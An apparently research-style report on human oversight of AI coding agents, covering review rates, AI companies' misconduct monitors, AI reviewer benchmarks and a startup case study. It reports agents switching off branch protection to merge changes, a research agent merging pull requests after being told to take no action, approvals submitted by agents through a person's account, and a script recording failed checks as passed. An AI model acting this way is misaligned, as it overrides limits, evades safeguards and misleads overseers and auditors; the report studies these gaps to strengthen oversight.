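The researchers found the least review on changes from 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. People reviewed fewer than 30% of these accounts' changes, down from about 50% in early 2024. In repositories that were active throughout, the figure was about 40%. The researchers selected these accounts by volume, whether or not they showed signs of AI, so the result is stronger evidence about high volume than about AI authorship. Limiting how many changes one account may have open at once would address volume, the better-supported cause.

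### Human review inside AI companies

AI companies have gone furthest in using software to choose what people review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) uses the companies' own disclosures to estimate how much of their agents' internal activity reaches a human reviewer. At OpenAI, automated monitors pass on between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 records of coding agents' work. At Anthropic, monitors on the most-used internal platform flag about 100,000 records a week, or one or two in every thousand. People read about 50 of those, which is at most one in a million of all records on the platform.

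These figures are not comparable with the 68% of pull requests that people reviewed at the software company, because the monitors look for misconduct, such as an agent trying to get around a restriction, and a single pull request may involve many agent records. A person may also approve the resulting code without seeing the record. But the figures do show that, at very high volume, people see almost nothing except what a monitor selects, so they will probably miss anything the monitor misses.

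This kind of review can also develop a backlog. If an incident produced 5,000 flags, reviewers working at Anthropic's usual rate would need 100 weeks to clear them, though the company would presumably assign more people. Responses can be slow even when a problem is detected quickly. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the agent took another two and a half hours.

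Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety and has tested both companies' monitors. They know of no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag, so outsiders can't tell how many problems those reviewers catch.

### How many bugs AI reviewers miss

If people can't read every change, the obvious replacement is an AI reviewer. Yang and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how well these tools find bugs. They took 1,000 past changes from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that a person later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and people found the rest afterwards. The AI reviewer received the change, its description and a copy of the project at that time. It was not told that there was a bug, and it had to list its findings in order of severity.

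The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, named the known bug among its first five findings in 71.9% of cases, at an average cost of about $3. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from five months earlier, had found 47.7% of all the bugs. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed.

The paper also gives a 50% detection rate for people, but this doesn't measure their skill, because half the bugs were chosen from those that reviewers had caught. The combined figure of 82.1% for people and AI depends on the same choice.

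The AI reviewers did worse on 800 changes from two of a large company's private repositories, and their bug detection fell by up to 25.5%. Finding those bugs more often required knowledge of the rest of the project, and the models could not have seen the code in training. Most companies' code is private, so these lower results are probably a better guide for them. The AI reviewers also had more difficulty with large changes, which is a problem because agents tend to submit large changes.

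The benchmark leaves out false alarms. Claude Opus 5 typically listed about six findings per change, and somebody has to decide which are real. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which expert developers given AI-written reviews found more minor issues but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

Developers' own experience is more favourable. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 78% said that AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. Yet those who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who did not. This is most likely because overloaded reviewers are quicker to try AI, but the survey provides no evidence that the tools have removed the overload.

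### When author and reviewer make the same mistake

The value of a second reviewer depends on whether the two reviewers miss different things. Suppose each misses 20% of defects. If their misses are independent, both miss the same defect in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. If the misses are correlated, the joint rate is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

where p is each reviewer's miss rate and r is the correlation. With r = 0.5 this gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%. Out of 100 defects, the first reviewer lets 20 through. An independent second reviewer catches 16 of those, while a correlated one catches only 8.

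*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents that review other AI agents. Two models from the same family share much of their training, so the same misunderstanding may lead one to write a bug and the other to accept it. If the reviewer also has no independent statement of what the code should do, it can only check the code against itself. In the worst case, the second model adds almost nothing. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, and the strength of the correlation between the models' errors has to be measured.

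People and AI reviewers seem to miss fairly different bugs. Claude Opus 5 missed about 20% of the bugs that people had caught and 36% of the bugs that people had missed. Bugs that are hard for people are therefore somewhat harder for the AI too, but the correlation between human and AI misses is only about 0.17. At that correlation, both would miss about 7% of defects in the example above. The estimate is rough, because bugs that surface after a merge may differ in other ways from those a reviewer catches. Even so, it is a good reason to use an AI reviewer alongside a person.

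AI reviewers overlap much more in the bugs they find and miss. On the bugs that had escaped human review, a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found 49.0%. If each run's misses were independent, three runs would together have found about 87%. When Yang and colleagues had another agent combine three runs into one list, it found 53.6%, at more than three times the cost. The combining agent may have dropped some correct findings, and only the first five findings counted, but 53.6% is still far below 87%.

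Using different companies' models did not help. A panel of one Anthropic model and two OpenAI models found 52.8% of the same bugs, slightly fewer than three runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models that suggests why. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were more alike, so the problem may persist as models improve.

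These results come close to the case that worries people most, a model reviewing code written by a model in the same family, but they don't test it directly. The changes in the benchmark date from 2015 to 2026, so people must have written much of the code. The benchmark can't show whether an AI reviewer would do better or worse on AI-written code.

One of its failures does show how an AI author could mislead an AI reviewer from any company. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what a condition was supposed to do, but the condition did something else. Every model approved the change. Coding agents routinely write comments and descriptions for their own changes. If an agent misunderstands the task, its explanation will probably contain the same misunderstanding, and a reviewer that trusts the explanation will repeat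 the error.

Tests the author never saw, the original request, or the result of running the code would also help here. The AI reviewers in the benchmark ran code in only about 8% of their steps and spent most of the rest reading and searching. In one case, Claude Opus 5 installed the software needed to build a project and proved that the finished product lacked a file, a bug other models had missed.

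### Tests that could settle the dispute

The disagreement about flat revert rates is hard to settle with the rates themselves, because serious faults are rare and may take years to appear. A team can get an answer sooner by measuring review directly.

The team could start by picking 200 merged changes at random from those approved without comment and paying experienced engineers to spend 30 minutes on each, or 100 hours in all. If the engineers find no serious faults, the true rate of such faults is probably below 1.5%, and the team has good grounds for letting similar changes merge without a person. If they find ten, the approvals were not providing the review that the rule was supposed to guarantee. The team should also include some changes with commented reviews, because careful readers may find just as many faults in those.

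A software team could measure how detection falls as reviewers get busier by adding known faults to proposed changes, recording whether the AI reviewer and the human reviewer catch them, and removing them before the merge. Pistillo and colleagues propose this kind of test for AI companies and note that American airport security already tests screeners this way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray displays. If reviewers catch 60% of the faults when they have 30 minutes and 40% when they have 7.5 minutes, about 100 faults at each workload would usually be enough to detect the difference. Comparing fault rates in real changes takes thousands of changes. Reviewers who suspect a test may read more carefully than usual, so the results would probably overstate how many faults they normally catch.

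The team could also ask approvers to explain what they approved. Bodkin and colleagues want independent auditors to do this at AI companies. People would have to explain a piece of work without help from AI, and a failed audit would halt any release that depends on that work. If a quarter of all work would fail, auditing 17 randomly chosen pieces would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. No AI company has tried these audits yet. A smaller team could pick a few approvals given without comment each month and ask the approver what the change does and how it could fail.

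To measure shared mistakes, researchers should have models from several companies write solutions to the same tasks, then have every model review every solution to see whether it misses more faults in code from its own family than in equally difficult code from others. They would need hidden tests to identify the faults, since another model might share the reviewer's blind spots. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) usefully suggests judging a reviewer by whether the final program is more correct than the first draft, which means counting the faults a review introduces as well as those it removes.

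A team would have to repeat any of these tests that involve an AI reviewer whenever it changed the reviewer's model. The best detection rate in Yang and colleagues' benchmark rose by 24 percentage points between February and July 2026, but in other pairs of models they compared, the newer one sometimes missed bugs that the older one had found.

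## What an approval proves when agents act through people's accounts

Counts of human reviews, like those from the company that doubled its output, are accurate only if each approval from a person's account came from that person. But an agent running under a developer's login can approve changes as well as write them, and GitHub records both as the developer's own actions. Even under a rule that requires a second person's approval, the record may look the same whether a person or only an agent reviewed the change.

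Suppose Maya's agent adds discount codes to a checkout page and opens a pull request. Her colleague Daniel asks his agent to review it. The agent reviews it and sends him a three-line summary, he replies "fine", and the agent submits an approval through his account. A script then merges the change. GitHub's record shows a change by Maya and an approval by Daniel. The record would be the same if Daniel had spent an hour on the code, or if he had been asleep and his agent had approved the change under a standing instruction.

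The example involves five acts: preparing the change, reviewing the code, deciding to accept it, submitting the approval and merging. When people worked by hand, the colleague who clicked the approve button had usually also done whatever review took place and decided to accept the change, so the approval entry was reasonable evidence of all three acts. Once agents can do any of them, the entry proves only that someone or something with access to Daniel's account submitted an approval.

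In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) distinguish accountability for merged code from endorsement, the clear acceptance of a particular change. A team can be accountable for code that none of its members endorsed.

### Bashi AI's agents and accounts

The most detailed evidence comes from Bashi AI, a London startup whose software analyses borrowers' financial documents for credit funds. Prospective clients wanted to know how it protects confidential files, so the company is preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an independent examination of its security controls. Under SOC 2, companies should authorise, test and approve changes in a controlled way. The standard doesn't require a second person to review them, but Bashi AI chose to use approvals by someone other than the author as its evidence.

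In October 2026, *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) compared GitHub's records with saved transcripts of the agents' sessions. Manji, the company's technical lead, had been directing many Claude Code sessions in parallel. One coordinated the work and ran the merges, another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and relayed approvals, and others wrote code. The sessions mostly used his GitHub account, which could also change the branch protection rules. The team's two software engineers ran agents through their own accounts, and no agent had a separate one.

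Bashi AI merged 786 pull requests between 21 July and 16 October. Manji linked 657 of them (84%) to agents, but only 229 carried a marker, such as a co-author line. The other 428 came from the lead's account without one. Manji counted these as agent work because the lead's agent sessions opened nearly all the lead's pull requests, and transcripts confirmed this for 330 of the 342 he could check. Another 66 unmarked changes came from the engineers' accounts, and agents may have helped with those. A maintenance bot submitted the remaining 63.

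Some sessions added markers and others didn't, so whether a change was marked depended more on the workflow than on who wrote the code. If Bashi AI had required extra review for marked changes, the rule would have missed about 65% of the changes that its technical lead attributed to agents, even if nobody had been dishonest.

The next table lists what Manji could establish about each act when the lead's account both approved and merged a change.

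| Act | Evidence | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the change | agent markers, and the session that opened the pull request | how much an agent wrote |
| Reviewing the code | the agent's own review, in its transcript | what any person read |
| Deciding to accept it | none | whether the lead or an agent decided |
| Submitting the approval | the account, from GitHub, and the session, from the transcript | nothing important |
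| Merging | the account, and the session or script that used it | who gave the instruction |

The one act with no evidence at all is the decision, which is the act that separation of duties is about.

### A test for each merge

Manji tested whether each merge met two conditions. First, an account other than the author's had to have approved the final revision of the pull request, with the approval still in force at the time of the merge. Second, the required check had to have run on that same revision, and the latest run to start before the merge had to have passed before it.

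An approval is not evidence about lines the author adds later. Similarly, a test that passes ten minutes after a merge may be reassuring, but it could not have stopped a faulty change from being merged.

The test uses the records of reviews and test runs instead of assuming that GitHub enforced the branch protection rules, so it can find merges that happened while the rules were off or on branches they didn't cover. A protected branch should already guarantee both conditions, which would make the test redundant there.

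| Period | Merges | Valid approval | Valid check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 |
| Enforced, from 3 October, into main | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 |
| Enforced, into other branches | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

These figures exclude the maintenance bot's changes. In the setup period, 264 changes were merged without prior approval from another account, and 22 more had approval only for an earlier revision. The team had not yet started working under the rule, so 103 out of 391 is a baseline, not a measure of how often people broke the rule. In the transition period, the team worked under the rule but made deliberate exceptions.

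From 3 October, all 263 of Bashi AI's merges into main met both conditions, up from 26% a few weeks earlier.

### The 71 approvals

All 263 merges had a valid approval. For 192 of them, it came from an engineer's account. For the other 71 (27%), it came only from the lead's account, and the transcripts show that an agent submitted every one of those approvals. In 57 of those 71 cases, the change also carried a marker showing that an agent had helped an engineer write it. GitHub's record of these 57 merges shows one person checking another's work, although agents took part in both the change and the approval.

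As the team intended, a session reviewed an engineer's pull request, confirmed that the tests had passed on the current revision, and approved it through the lead's account. Sometimes the session was passing on the lead's decision. At other times he left the decision to a session, with instructions to look hard for faults. He kept no record of which approvals he had decided himself.

Manji therefore concludes that nobody can establish who decided on the 71 approvals, so they can't be counted as 71 merges without a human decision. If every approval from an engineer's account reflected that engineer's own decision, people decided on between 192 and 263 of the merges, or 73% to 100%. Further analysis of the same records can't narrow that range, because they never contained the missing information.

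Separation of duties is meant to catch mistakes and prevent fraud, and the uncertainty affects both. All the agents ran Claude Code, so where no person decided whether to approve a change, one Claude session was probably reviewing another's work and might have repeated its mistakes. A dishonest engineer might have needed to get a harmful change past only the lead's agent. The study did not compare faults in the 71 merges with faults in the others, so it can't show whether any of this did harm.

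The case is also limited to one repository and three people, and the enforced period lasted two weeks. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record and wrote the paper with Claude's help. The transcripts came only from his machine, so he could not check whether agents had submitted any of the engineers' approvals. No auditor has yet assessed the company's evidence, and outsiders can't inspect the underlying records because they are confidential.

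His method of matching agents' commands to events on GitHub seems fairly reliable. When he checked 30 matches by hand, 29 were correct, and in the other an agent had performed the merge, but with a later command. The main finding is also unflattering to the company that reports it. The finding is good evidence that an ordinary approval gate can hide who made the decision, but the 27% figure doesn't show how often this happens elsewhere.

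### Merges that lacked the evidence

The test also found that some merges made after the team adopted the rule didn't meet both conditions. Eighteen of these were made during the transition period. One of the 18 went into a working branch that the rule didn't cover. The other 17 went into main or the production branch (the one that customers' software runs from) and violated the company's rule.

Agents made most of these merges possible by suspending enforcement. During an urgent security repair, a script run by an agent switched off part of the protection before each merge and restored it immediately afterwards. In an earlier case, enforcement was suspended for ten seconds. Inspecting the settings that evening would not have revealed the change. Thirteen of the 17 changes received approvals from people's accounts after the merge, though the people may not have given those approvals themselves.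 The other four never received an approval.

The agents could do this because they shared the lead's credentials. His account could approve changes, merge them and alter the protection rules, so any session using it could do all three, whatever job he had given it. Every change to the rules that Manji found in the transcripts came from an agent session. The weakness is old, and a person using the same account could have done the same, but for an agent it was a routine step that a script could repeat for each merge.

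In another fault, on 1 October, the merge script recorded four changes as having passed the required check when they had not. It had read a general summary of the test results instead of the result of that check, which had failed on three changes and had not started on the fourth before the merge. Because enforcement was off, the script was the only safeguard left. The company's change log then repeated the mistake, so an auditor who relied on it would have believed that all four had passed. The team later corrected the script and wrote a rule against recording a pass without looking at the check itself.

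The fastest case came on 14 October, when full protection was in force on main. Agents had built a redesign as a stack, a chain of pull requests each adding to the branch before it. An engineer approved all eight parts, and an agent then merged the upper seven down the chain in 58 seconds. Each merge changed the next pull request, so six of the seven approvals no longer matched the revisions the agent merged. Tests on those six revisions began 8 to 11 minutes after the merges.

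This broke no rule because the gate covered only main and production, and all six sets of tests eventually passed. The gate also worked on main, because GitHub cancelled the engineer's old approval before the combined change got there, and the change went in only after the engineer gave a new one and the required check passed. But the engineer now had to approve 1,325 changed lines in 56 files as a single change, and the record doesn't show whether they looked at all of it again before doing so.

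An auditor who counted all merges in the repository would find six with stale approvals, each apparently by the technical lead, while one who looked only at main would find one properly approved change. Both counts would be correct, so a company's claim that it approves "every merge" means little until it says which branches the claim covers.

### Instructions without enforcement

The team had also tried telling agents what not to do. In August, an agent session started a second agent to do research and explicitly told it to report back and take no action. The second agent merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. The team learned of this from a routine query, not from the agent's report.

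Between 21 September and 8 October, the team wrote 45 standing corrections for agents to read in later sessions. Technical mechanisms enforced only three of them and partly enforced seven more. The other 35 existed only as written instructions. The exact split is uncertain because a model helped sort the corrections and no second person checked the result, but the imbalance is large.

Written instructions may still prevent many mistakes, although Manji did not measure how often agents obeyed them. But the instructions are weak evidence for an auditor because they show only what the team wanted. An auditor could rule out merges by agents if the agents lacked permission to merge. At Bashi AI, a session told not to merge could still merge any approved change, and GitHub would record the lead as having merged it.

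### What the engineers read

Two days after the study period ended, Manji asked the two engineers, E1 and E2, about their reviews. On a scale of agreement from 1 to 5, E1 gave a 3 and E2 a 4 to the statement that they read and understood every changed line. They were less sure that they could tell when an agent had prepared a colleague's change, rating that 2 and 3.

Agents read the diff, ran the tests and drafted the review for E1. E1 then checked their findings against real data or running software, read the exact text to be posted, and decided whether to approve. An approval from E1 therefore means that a person examined an agent's findings and accepted the change, but not that the person read the code. The person may never learn of a fault that the agent missed.

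This practice also makes written comments a weaker measure of human review. The engineer who approved the eight stacked pull requests within ten minutes left a written review of 459 to 870 characters on each. The company study discussed earlier would count these as human reviews with comments, but if agents draft the comments, the text is mainly evidence of what the agents read.

Both engineers said review mattered most when they tested a change against something outside the diff. E1 ran one new test five times and it failed three times, although it had been "green by luck" in CI. The team fixed it before merging. E2 mentioned trying boundary values, the smallest and largest inputs a program should handle, and said review added little when it meant just reading the diff "like a model would". This fits the benchmark of AI reviewers, where building the project exposed a fault that other models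 had missed.

E1 said the least useful approvals were repeats. Between 28 September and 16 October, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals because someone had since changed the code. In 29 of these, the new commit only brought the branch up to date with main. E1 said that approving an unchanged diff again took "close to zero effort". Cancelling stale approvals is still a sensible precaution, but it means the record includes many approvals that involved almost no review.

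A conditional approval is also risky because the change can be merged before the condition is met. On 16 October, E1 approved two agent-built pull requests on the condition that somebody fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the lead's account merged both changes without the fix. E1 later submitted the fix for one of them separately.

A gate checks for an approval but not for conditions in the accompanying comment. If the comment asks for a fix before merging, a colleague merging by hand might read it and wait, but a script that looks only for an approval will merge the change anyway. A reviewer who needs something fixed first therefore has to withhold approval and request changes, even if the fix is tiny.

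Only two people responded, and both report to the author, so their answers can't show how most engineers review agents' work. The conditional approvals are stronger evidence because Manji could trace them in GitHub's records.

### How common shared accounts are

Researchers have trouble detecting this problem in public repositories. Chung and Hassan examined who started and who merged 29,585 pull requests involving coding agents, also from the AIDev dataset. Copilot, Devin and Cursor started at least 96% of the pull requests attributed to them, but automated accounts carried out only 54 merges, or 0.24% of all merges in the study.

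In 33 of these 54 merges, a person had completed a review before the bot merged the change. The other 21 had no recorded review, but a person may have set up automatic merging for changes that pass their tests. Chung and Hassan therefore treat 21 as an upper limit on the merges that agents decided for themselves.

That limit applies only to agents whose accounts can be identified as automated. The study classed an account as automated if GitHub listed it as a bot or if its name contained a word such as "copilot" or "devin". By this method, all 317 merges that the lead's account made at Bashi AI between 28 September and 16 October would count as human, though agent sessions demonstrably issued at least 262 of them. So the study shows that nearly all merges are still made through people's accounts, but it can't show that people made them. Chung and Hassan also point out that a 30-second "looks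 good to me" and a thorough review are identical in their data.

Survey evidence suggests that Bashi AI's arrangement is not unusual. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations surveyed could not clearly tell agents' actions from people's. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) adds that agents could operate under a human user's identity in 31% of organisations, while 43% used shared or generic service accounts. Only 36% gave agents dedicated identities. Many organisations used several of these methods.

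The survey covered agents of every kind, and only 35% of respondents reported agents in CI or other development pipelines. It did not ask whether agents approve code. *AI agents blur human access lines in enterprise systems* (Knowles, 2026) reports that Aembit commissioned the research. Aembit sells tools for controlling software's access to other systems, so it benefits if the problem looks widespread. The figures suggest that shared identities are common, but how often they lead to approvals like the 71 is unknown.

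GitHub dealt with a simpler version of the problem before coding agents existed. In January 2022, it introduced a setting to stop GitHub Actions, its automation service, from approving pull requests (GitHub, 2022). Without this setting, a developer could use a workflow to supply the required approval and then merge a change that no other user had reviewed. GitHub allowed these approvals by default so that existing workflows would not break.

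A setting like that works because the automation approves under its own name. Copilot's approvals also appear under Copilot's name, so a team can decide whether to count them, and an auditor can see which changes relied on them. When an agent uses Daniel's login, the platform cannot distinguish the agent's approval from his.

### An auditor's reading of the record

By 16 October, 43 of the 71 merges had reached production. Manji expects a SOC 2 auditor to look there and to assume that the technical lead submitted the approvals personally. If an auditor picked 25 of the 263 merges at random, about seven would probably have agent-submitted approvals. All 25 would pass an inspection that compared only accounts, revisions and times.

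Financial auditors have dealt with a similar weakness in managers' signatures. *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, warns that a sign-off on a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review is effective. It tells auditors to find out how the reviewer identified and investigated significant differences, what they concluded, and whether they had the authority and competence to do the job.

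The alert also says that auditors can't infer that a control works from the absence of errors in the accounts alone. Likewise, a flat revert rate doesn't by itself prove that a software team's reviews are effective. The alert concerns financial reporting and doesn't bind a SOC 2 auditor, but an approval on GitHub is also a sign-off, and an auditor could ask the same questions about it.

Bashi AI could answer some of these questions about E1's approvals. E1 can describe checking the agents' findings against real data, and could repeat the check on a sample. For the 71, the company can produce an agent's review if it still has the transcript. Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so a team that doesn't save them may have only the account name by the time an auditor arrives. The lead can't supply the missing decisions from memory.

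Manji plans to disclose the agent-submitted approvals in the company's description of its controls. He also plans to give agents their own identities, but they were still using his account three days after the study period ended.

Disclosure would bring the company closer to the Claude Code team's position on its lowest-risk changes. That team openly exempts them from human approval, so nobody should assume that a person decided to accept them. Bashi AI's rule was formally stricter because it required another account to approve every merge into main, but it may have provided no more human judgement for the 71. If a team applies one rule to every change, it also needs to state what an approval means, such as "a person checked the agents' findings and accepted the change". Otherwise, two changes can meet the same rule with very different amounts of protection, and an auditor can't tell them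 apart.

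## How automation multiplies privileged exceptions

A privileged exception is any permission or route that lets an actor, or a class of changes, avoid a gate that others must pass. Most teams have some, and platforms increasingly offer them for bots and agents. A change merged under an exception may have no approval on file. By contrast, after Bashi AI began enforcing its rule, GitHub had an approval on file for every merge into main, although nobody can establish who made the decision for 71 of them.

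Some see these exceptions as a harmless convenience, since a bot that has made the same routine edit for years hardly needs a colleague's approval each time. Others see them as the main weakness in a team's checks, because even the strictest rule can't catch problems in changes that are exempt from it. Which view is right depends largely on whether anyone reviews those changes afterwards and how far a bad one can spread before someone stops it.

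### Kinds of exception

The mildest kind of exception is a bypass, a deliberate and logged override of a gate for one change. For example, Maya might merge a fix despite an unrelated failing test. An exemption is a standing permission under which the gate doesn't apply to an actor, so nobody makes a decision each time. An emergency change goes in first, and people review it afterwards under a recorded procedure.

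Somebody must also have the authority to edit the gate, because otherwise a required check whose server had shut down for good would block every merge. On GitHub, administrators and anyone whose role includes permission to edit the rules have this authority (GitHub, *Creating rulesets for a repository*). They can also disable a ruleset temporarily (GitHub, *Managing rulesets for repositories in your organization*). They, or an agent using their login, can switch a rule off, merge a change and switch the rule back on, as agents did at Bashi AI.

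Some exceptions are easy to miss because nobody granted them. A company may test every software release and deploy it in stages, while a change to a setting goes live everywhere within seconds through a separate system that never had those safeguards.

| Exception | Example | What a reviewer can find afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One-off bypass | merging past an unrelated failing test | a log entry for each use |
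| Standing exemption | a bot that pushes straight to main | its place on the exemption list, and its commits |
| Emergency change | a security fix deployed at night | a record that calls for a later review |
| Authority to edit the gate | disabling a ruleset for one minute | the change of settings, if the platform logs it |
| Route without the gate | a setting that goes live everywhere at once | whatever that route happens to log |

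A bypass can become an exemption in practice without anyone editing a setting. If a program overrides the same rule on every merge, the log has an entry for each override, but nobody is deciding whether the change warrants it.

### GitHub's exceptions for automation

GitHub offered exceptions for automation well before coding agents were common. GitHub's *Allow bypassing required pull requests* (2021) let administrators exempt chosen people and teams from the pull request rules, and gave the example of an automated process that changes a repository directly. GitHub's *Repository rules public beta updates* (2023) made apps and bots eligible for exceptions across a whole organisation. It also added a stricter option that requires an actor to open a pull request before bypassing the rules. The actor can still merge without approval, but the pull request and the audit log record what it did.

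In September 2025, GitHub added the "exempt" type. An exemption silently skips enforcement, whereas an ordinary bypass requires the actor to choose to override the rules and creates prominent entries in the audit log. GitHub recommends exemptions for "trusted, high-volume automation" and for migrations, where friction would slow a team down.

GitHub's *Setting ruleset bypasses for repository migrations* describes a clearly reasonable exemption. When a company moves its repositories to GitHub, an import service pushes the data in large batches, and checking each batch against the company's rules can take so long that the move fails. An ordinary bypass doesn't help because GitHub still evaluates the rules before offering the override, so the company has to exempt migrations. The exemption covers only the import service's own route, so ordinary users can't use it to push to an existing repository.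 GitHub considers it safe to leave in place after the migration ends.

In November 2025, GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* introduced a way to exempt the agent from a repository's rules while keeping them for people. The agent could not comply with some common rules, such as a requirement to sign commits, and GitHub had automatically disabled it in any repository that had such a rule. The likely alternative, relaxing the rules for everybody, was worse. Five months earlier, a developer had concluded in *GitHub Copilot and Signed Commits* (2025) that it was time to relax the signing requirement.

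GitHub attaches a bypass to a whole ruleset, not to a single rule, so the exception is narrow only if the team has arranged its rules carefully. If the same ruleset requires signed commits and approval, an app excused from signing can also skip approval. The potential damage is more limited with Copilot's agent, which can't merge its own work, than with other apps that can.

The reason for the exception also disappeared quickly. In April 2026, GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) announced that the agent now signs every commit and works in repositories that require signatures. The announcement did not mention the bypasses that teams had already granted. A team that added one in November would no longer have needed it for signing by spring, but somebody would have had to remember to remove it.

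In March 2026, GitHub extended exemptions to push protection, a check that blocks a push containing passwords or keys. A person whose push is blocked can remove the password or key, or ask to bypass the check. Companies have been able to find these bypasses in the audit log since 2022 (GitHub, *Secret scanning push protection bypasses are now shown in the audit log*, 2022). An exempt actor's push skips the check, and GitHub creates no bypass request (GitHub, *Push protection exemptions for roles, teams, and apps*).

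An exemption from push protection is convenient for a program that pushes many commits with nobody there to answer a prompt. But GitHub warns in *Exempting trusted actors from push protection* that exemptions "may lead to leaked secrets, and should be granted with caution". The risk is hard to justify for an agent that writes new code, because the agent may copy a password from a settings file into a test. It is easier to justify for a bot that only changes version numbers, though such a bot would seldom trigger the check.

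### From special case to setup step

An administrator who grants an exception after arguing with colleagues has probably thought about it, but an administrator can also grant one just by following a step in the installation instructions.

Mintlify, which hosts documentation websites, has an app that can merge its own updates. Mintlify's *Configure automerge* tells customers to add the app to the bypass list of every ruleset that covers the branch they publish from, including organisation-wide rulesets, and to choose the "Always" mode. The customer then confirms that people still need an approval and passing checks on that branch. If any ruleset lacks the entry, the app opens a pull request and leaves it unmerged.

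For a repository that holds only documentation, this is a sensible trade, much like the lowest risk tier at Anthropic. But the instructions are the same for a repository that also holds the product's code, where the bypass covers the whole branch and a customer would be relying on the app to stay within its own folder.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs' *Exempting Service Accounts and GitHub Apps* sets out a standing procedure for exempting automation from the department's required code scanning, and the procedure doesn't require an end date. Its example is Argo CD, a deployment tool that may need to push directly to the main branch. To exempt a service account (an account that belongs to a program), the developer opens a support ticket and staff add the account to a team called Bots. If an app is in a repository with its own ruleset, the repository's administrator can exempt it without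 a ticket.

Neither organisation is being careless. A deployment tool's routine edits may gain little from a security scan, and the department does have a person handle some requests. But lists like these will tend to grow, because an exemption takes a few minutes to grant and no work to keep, while removing one means finding out what might stop working.

GitHub has also made exceptions easier to grant. Under rulesets, administrators could originally grant a bypass only to a team or role, so some created a team just to hold one service account. GitHub later let them grant one directly to a single account, which it called a frequently requested feature.

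The pause before Copilot's tests run also became optional. GitHub introduced it in April 2025 (GitHub, 2025) and let administrators remove it eleven months later, because the wait slows developers who want to know whether the tests pass. The delay annoys developers every day, but a token may never leak, so a team that decides by daily experience will usually remove the pause.

### Exception rates at higher volume

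Suppose a team merges 500 changes a week and grants a logged bypass for 2% of them, or 10 a week. A senior engineer has time to examine 15 bypasses a week, at about 20 minutes each, so she reviews every one.

Agents then raise the volume twelvefold to 6,000 changes a week, about the same increase as Anthropic's between May and September 2026. The team still grants a bypass for 2% of changes, which is now 120 a week. The engineer reviews 15 of them, so the backlog grows by 105 each week.

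| | 500 changes a week | 6,000 at the same rate | 6,000 at a lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception rate | 2% | 2% | 0.25% |
| Exceptions a week | 10 | 120 | 15 |
| Reviews available | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Weekly growth in backlog | 0 | 105 | 0 |

After eight weeks, 840 bypasses are waiting for review. If the engineer reviews them in order, she will reach the newest one more than a year later. By then, other code will depend on it and nobody will remember why it was urgent. To keep up, the team would need eight reviewers working at her pace, or it would have to cut the exception rate to 0.25%.

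Few teams have grown like this. If volume rises by half, as GitLab reported for its customers, the team has 750 changes and 15 bypasses a week, and the engineer just keeps up. Such a team has some warning, because it can calculate the volume at which she will run out of time.

She could also review a random 15 of the 120 bypasses, which gives each one a 12.5% chance of review. If one bypass a week lets through a harmful change, she has a 41% chance of finding at least one within four weeks and an 82% chance within thirteen. Sampling will probably reveal a recurring problem eventually, but it is a poor way to stop a particular harmful change.

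The rate may not stay at 2%. If a test that fails at random causes 90 of the 120 bypasses, fixing it leaves 30, which is still twice what the engineer can handle. The rate could also rise, because an agent blocked by a gate can send an override request immediately and another a minute later, where a person would hesitate out of embarrassment. Someone who grants 120 overrides a week is also unlikely to consider each one as carefully as when they granted ten.

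### Exemptions and the exception rate

A standing exemption improves these figures without improving protection. Suppose one bot accounts for 110 of the team's 120 weekly bypasses, and an administrator tired of the log entries exempts it. Recorded exceptions fall to 10 a week and the rate drops from 2% to about 0.17%, well below the target. The engineer now finishes reviewing her list every Friday, but the bot still merges 110 changes a week that bypass the gate.

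If the bot's output doubles, 220 changes a week skip the gate and the log still has 10 entries. The number of unreviewed changes grows with the exempt actor's output, but exempt changes create no review work, so no backlog builds up to alert anyone. The main difference between exempting a person and exempting a program is volume. A senior developer with an exemption might push five changes a day, while an agent with the same permission could push hundreds.

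Each commit stays in the repository's history, so a team can list everything an exempt account has merged and read a sample, but somebody has to think of doing it. To get an accurate exception rate, a team should count all the changes that avoided a gate, including those from exempt accounts, not just the overrides in the log.

An exemption also transfers more easily than the team may expect. If developers run an AI agent through a service account that used to belong to a simple script, the agent gets the script's exemption, even though the team trusted the script because it could make only one kind of edit. Anyone who steals an exempt program's credentials can also use its exemption.

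### The Kiro incident at AWS

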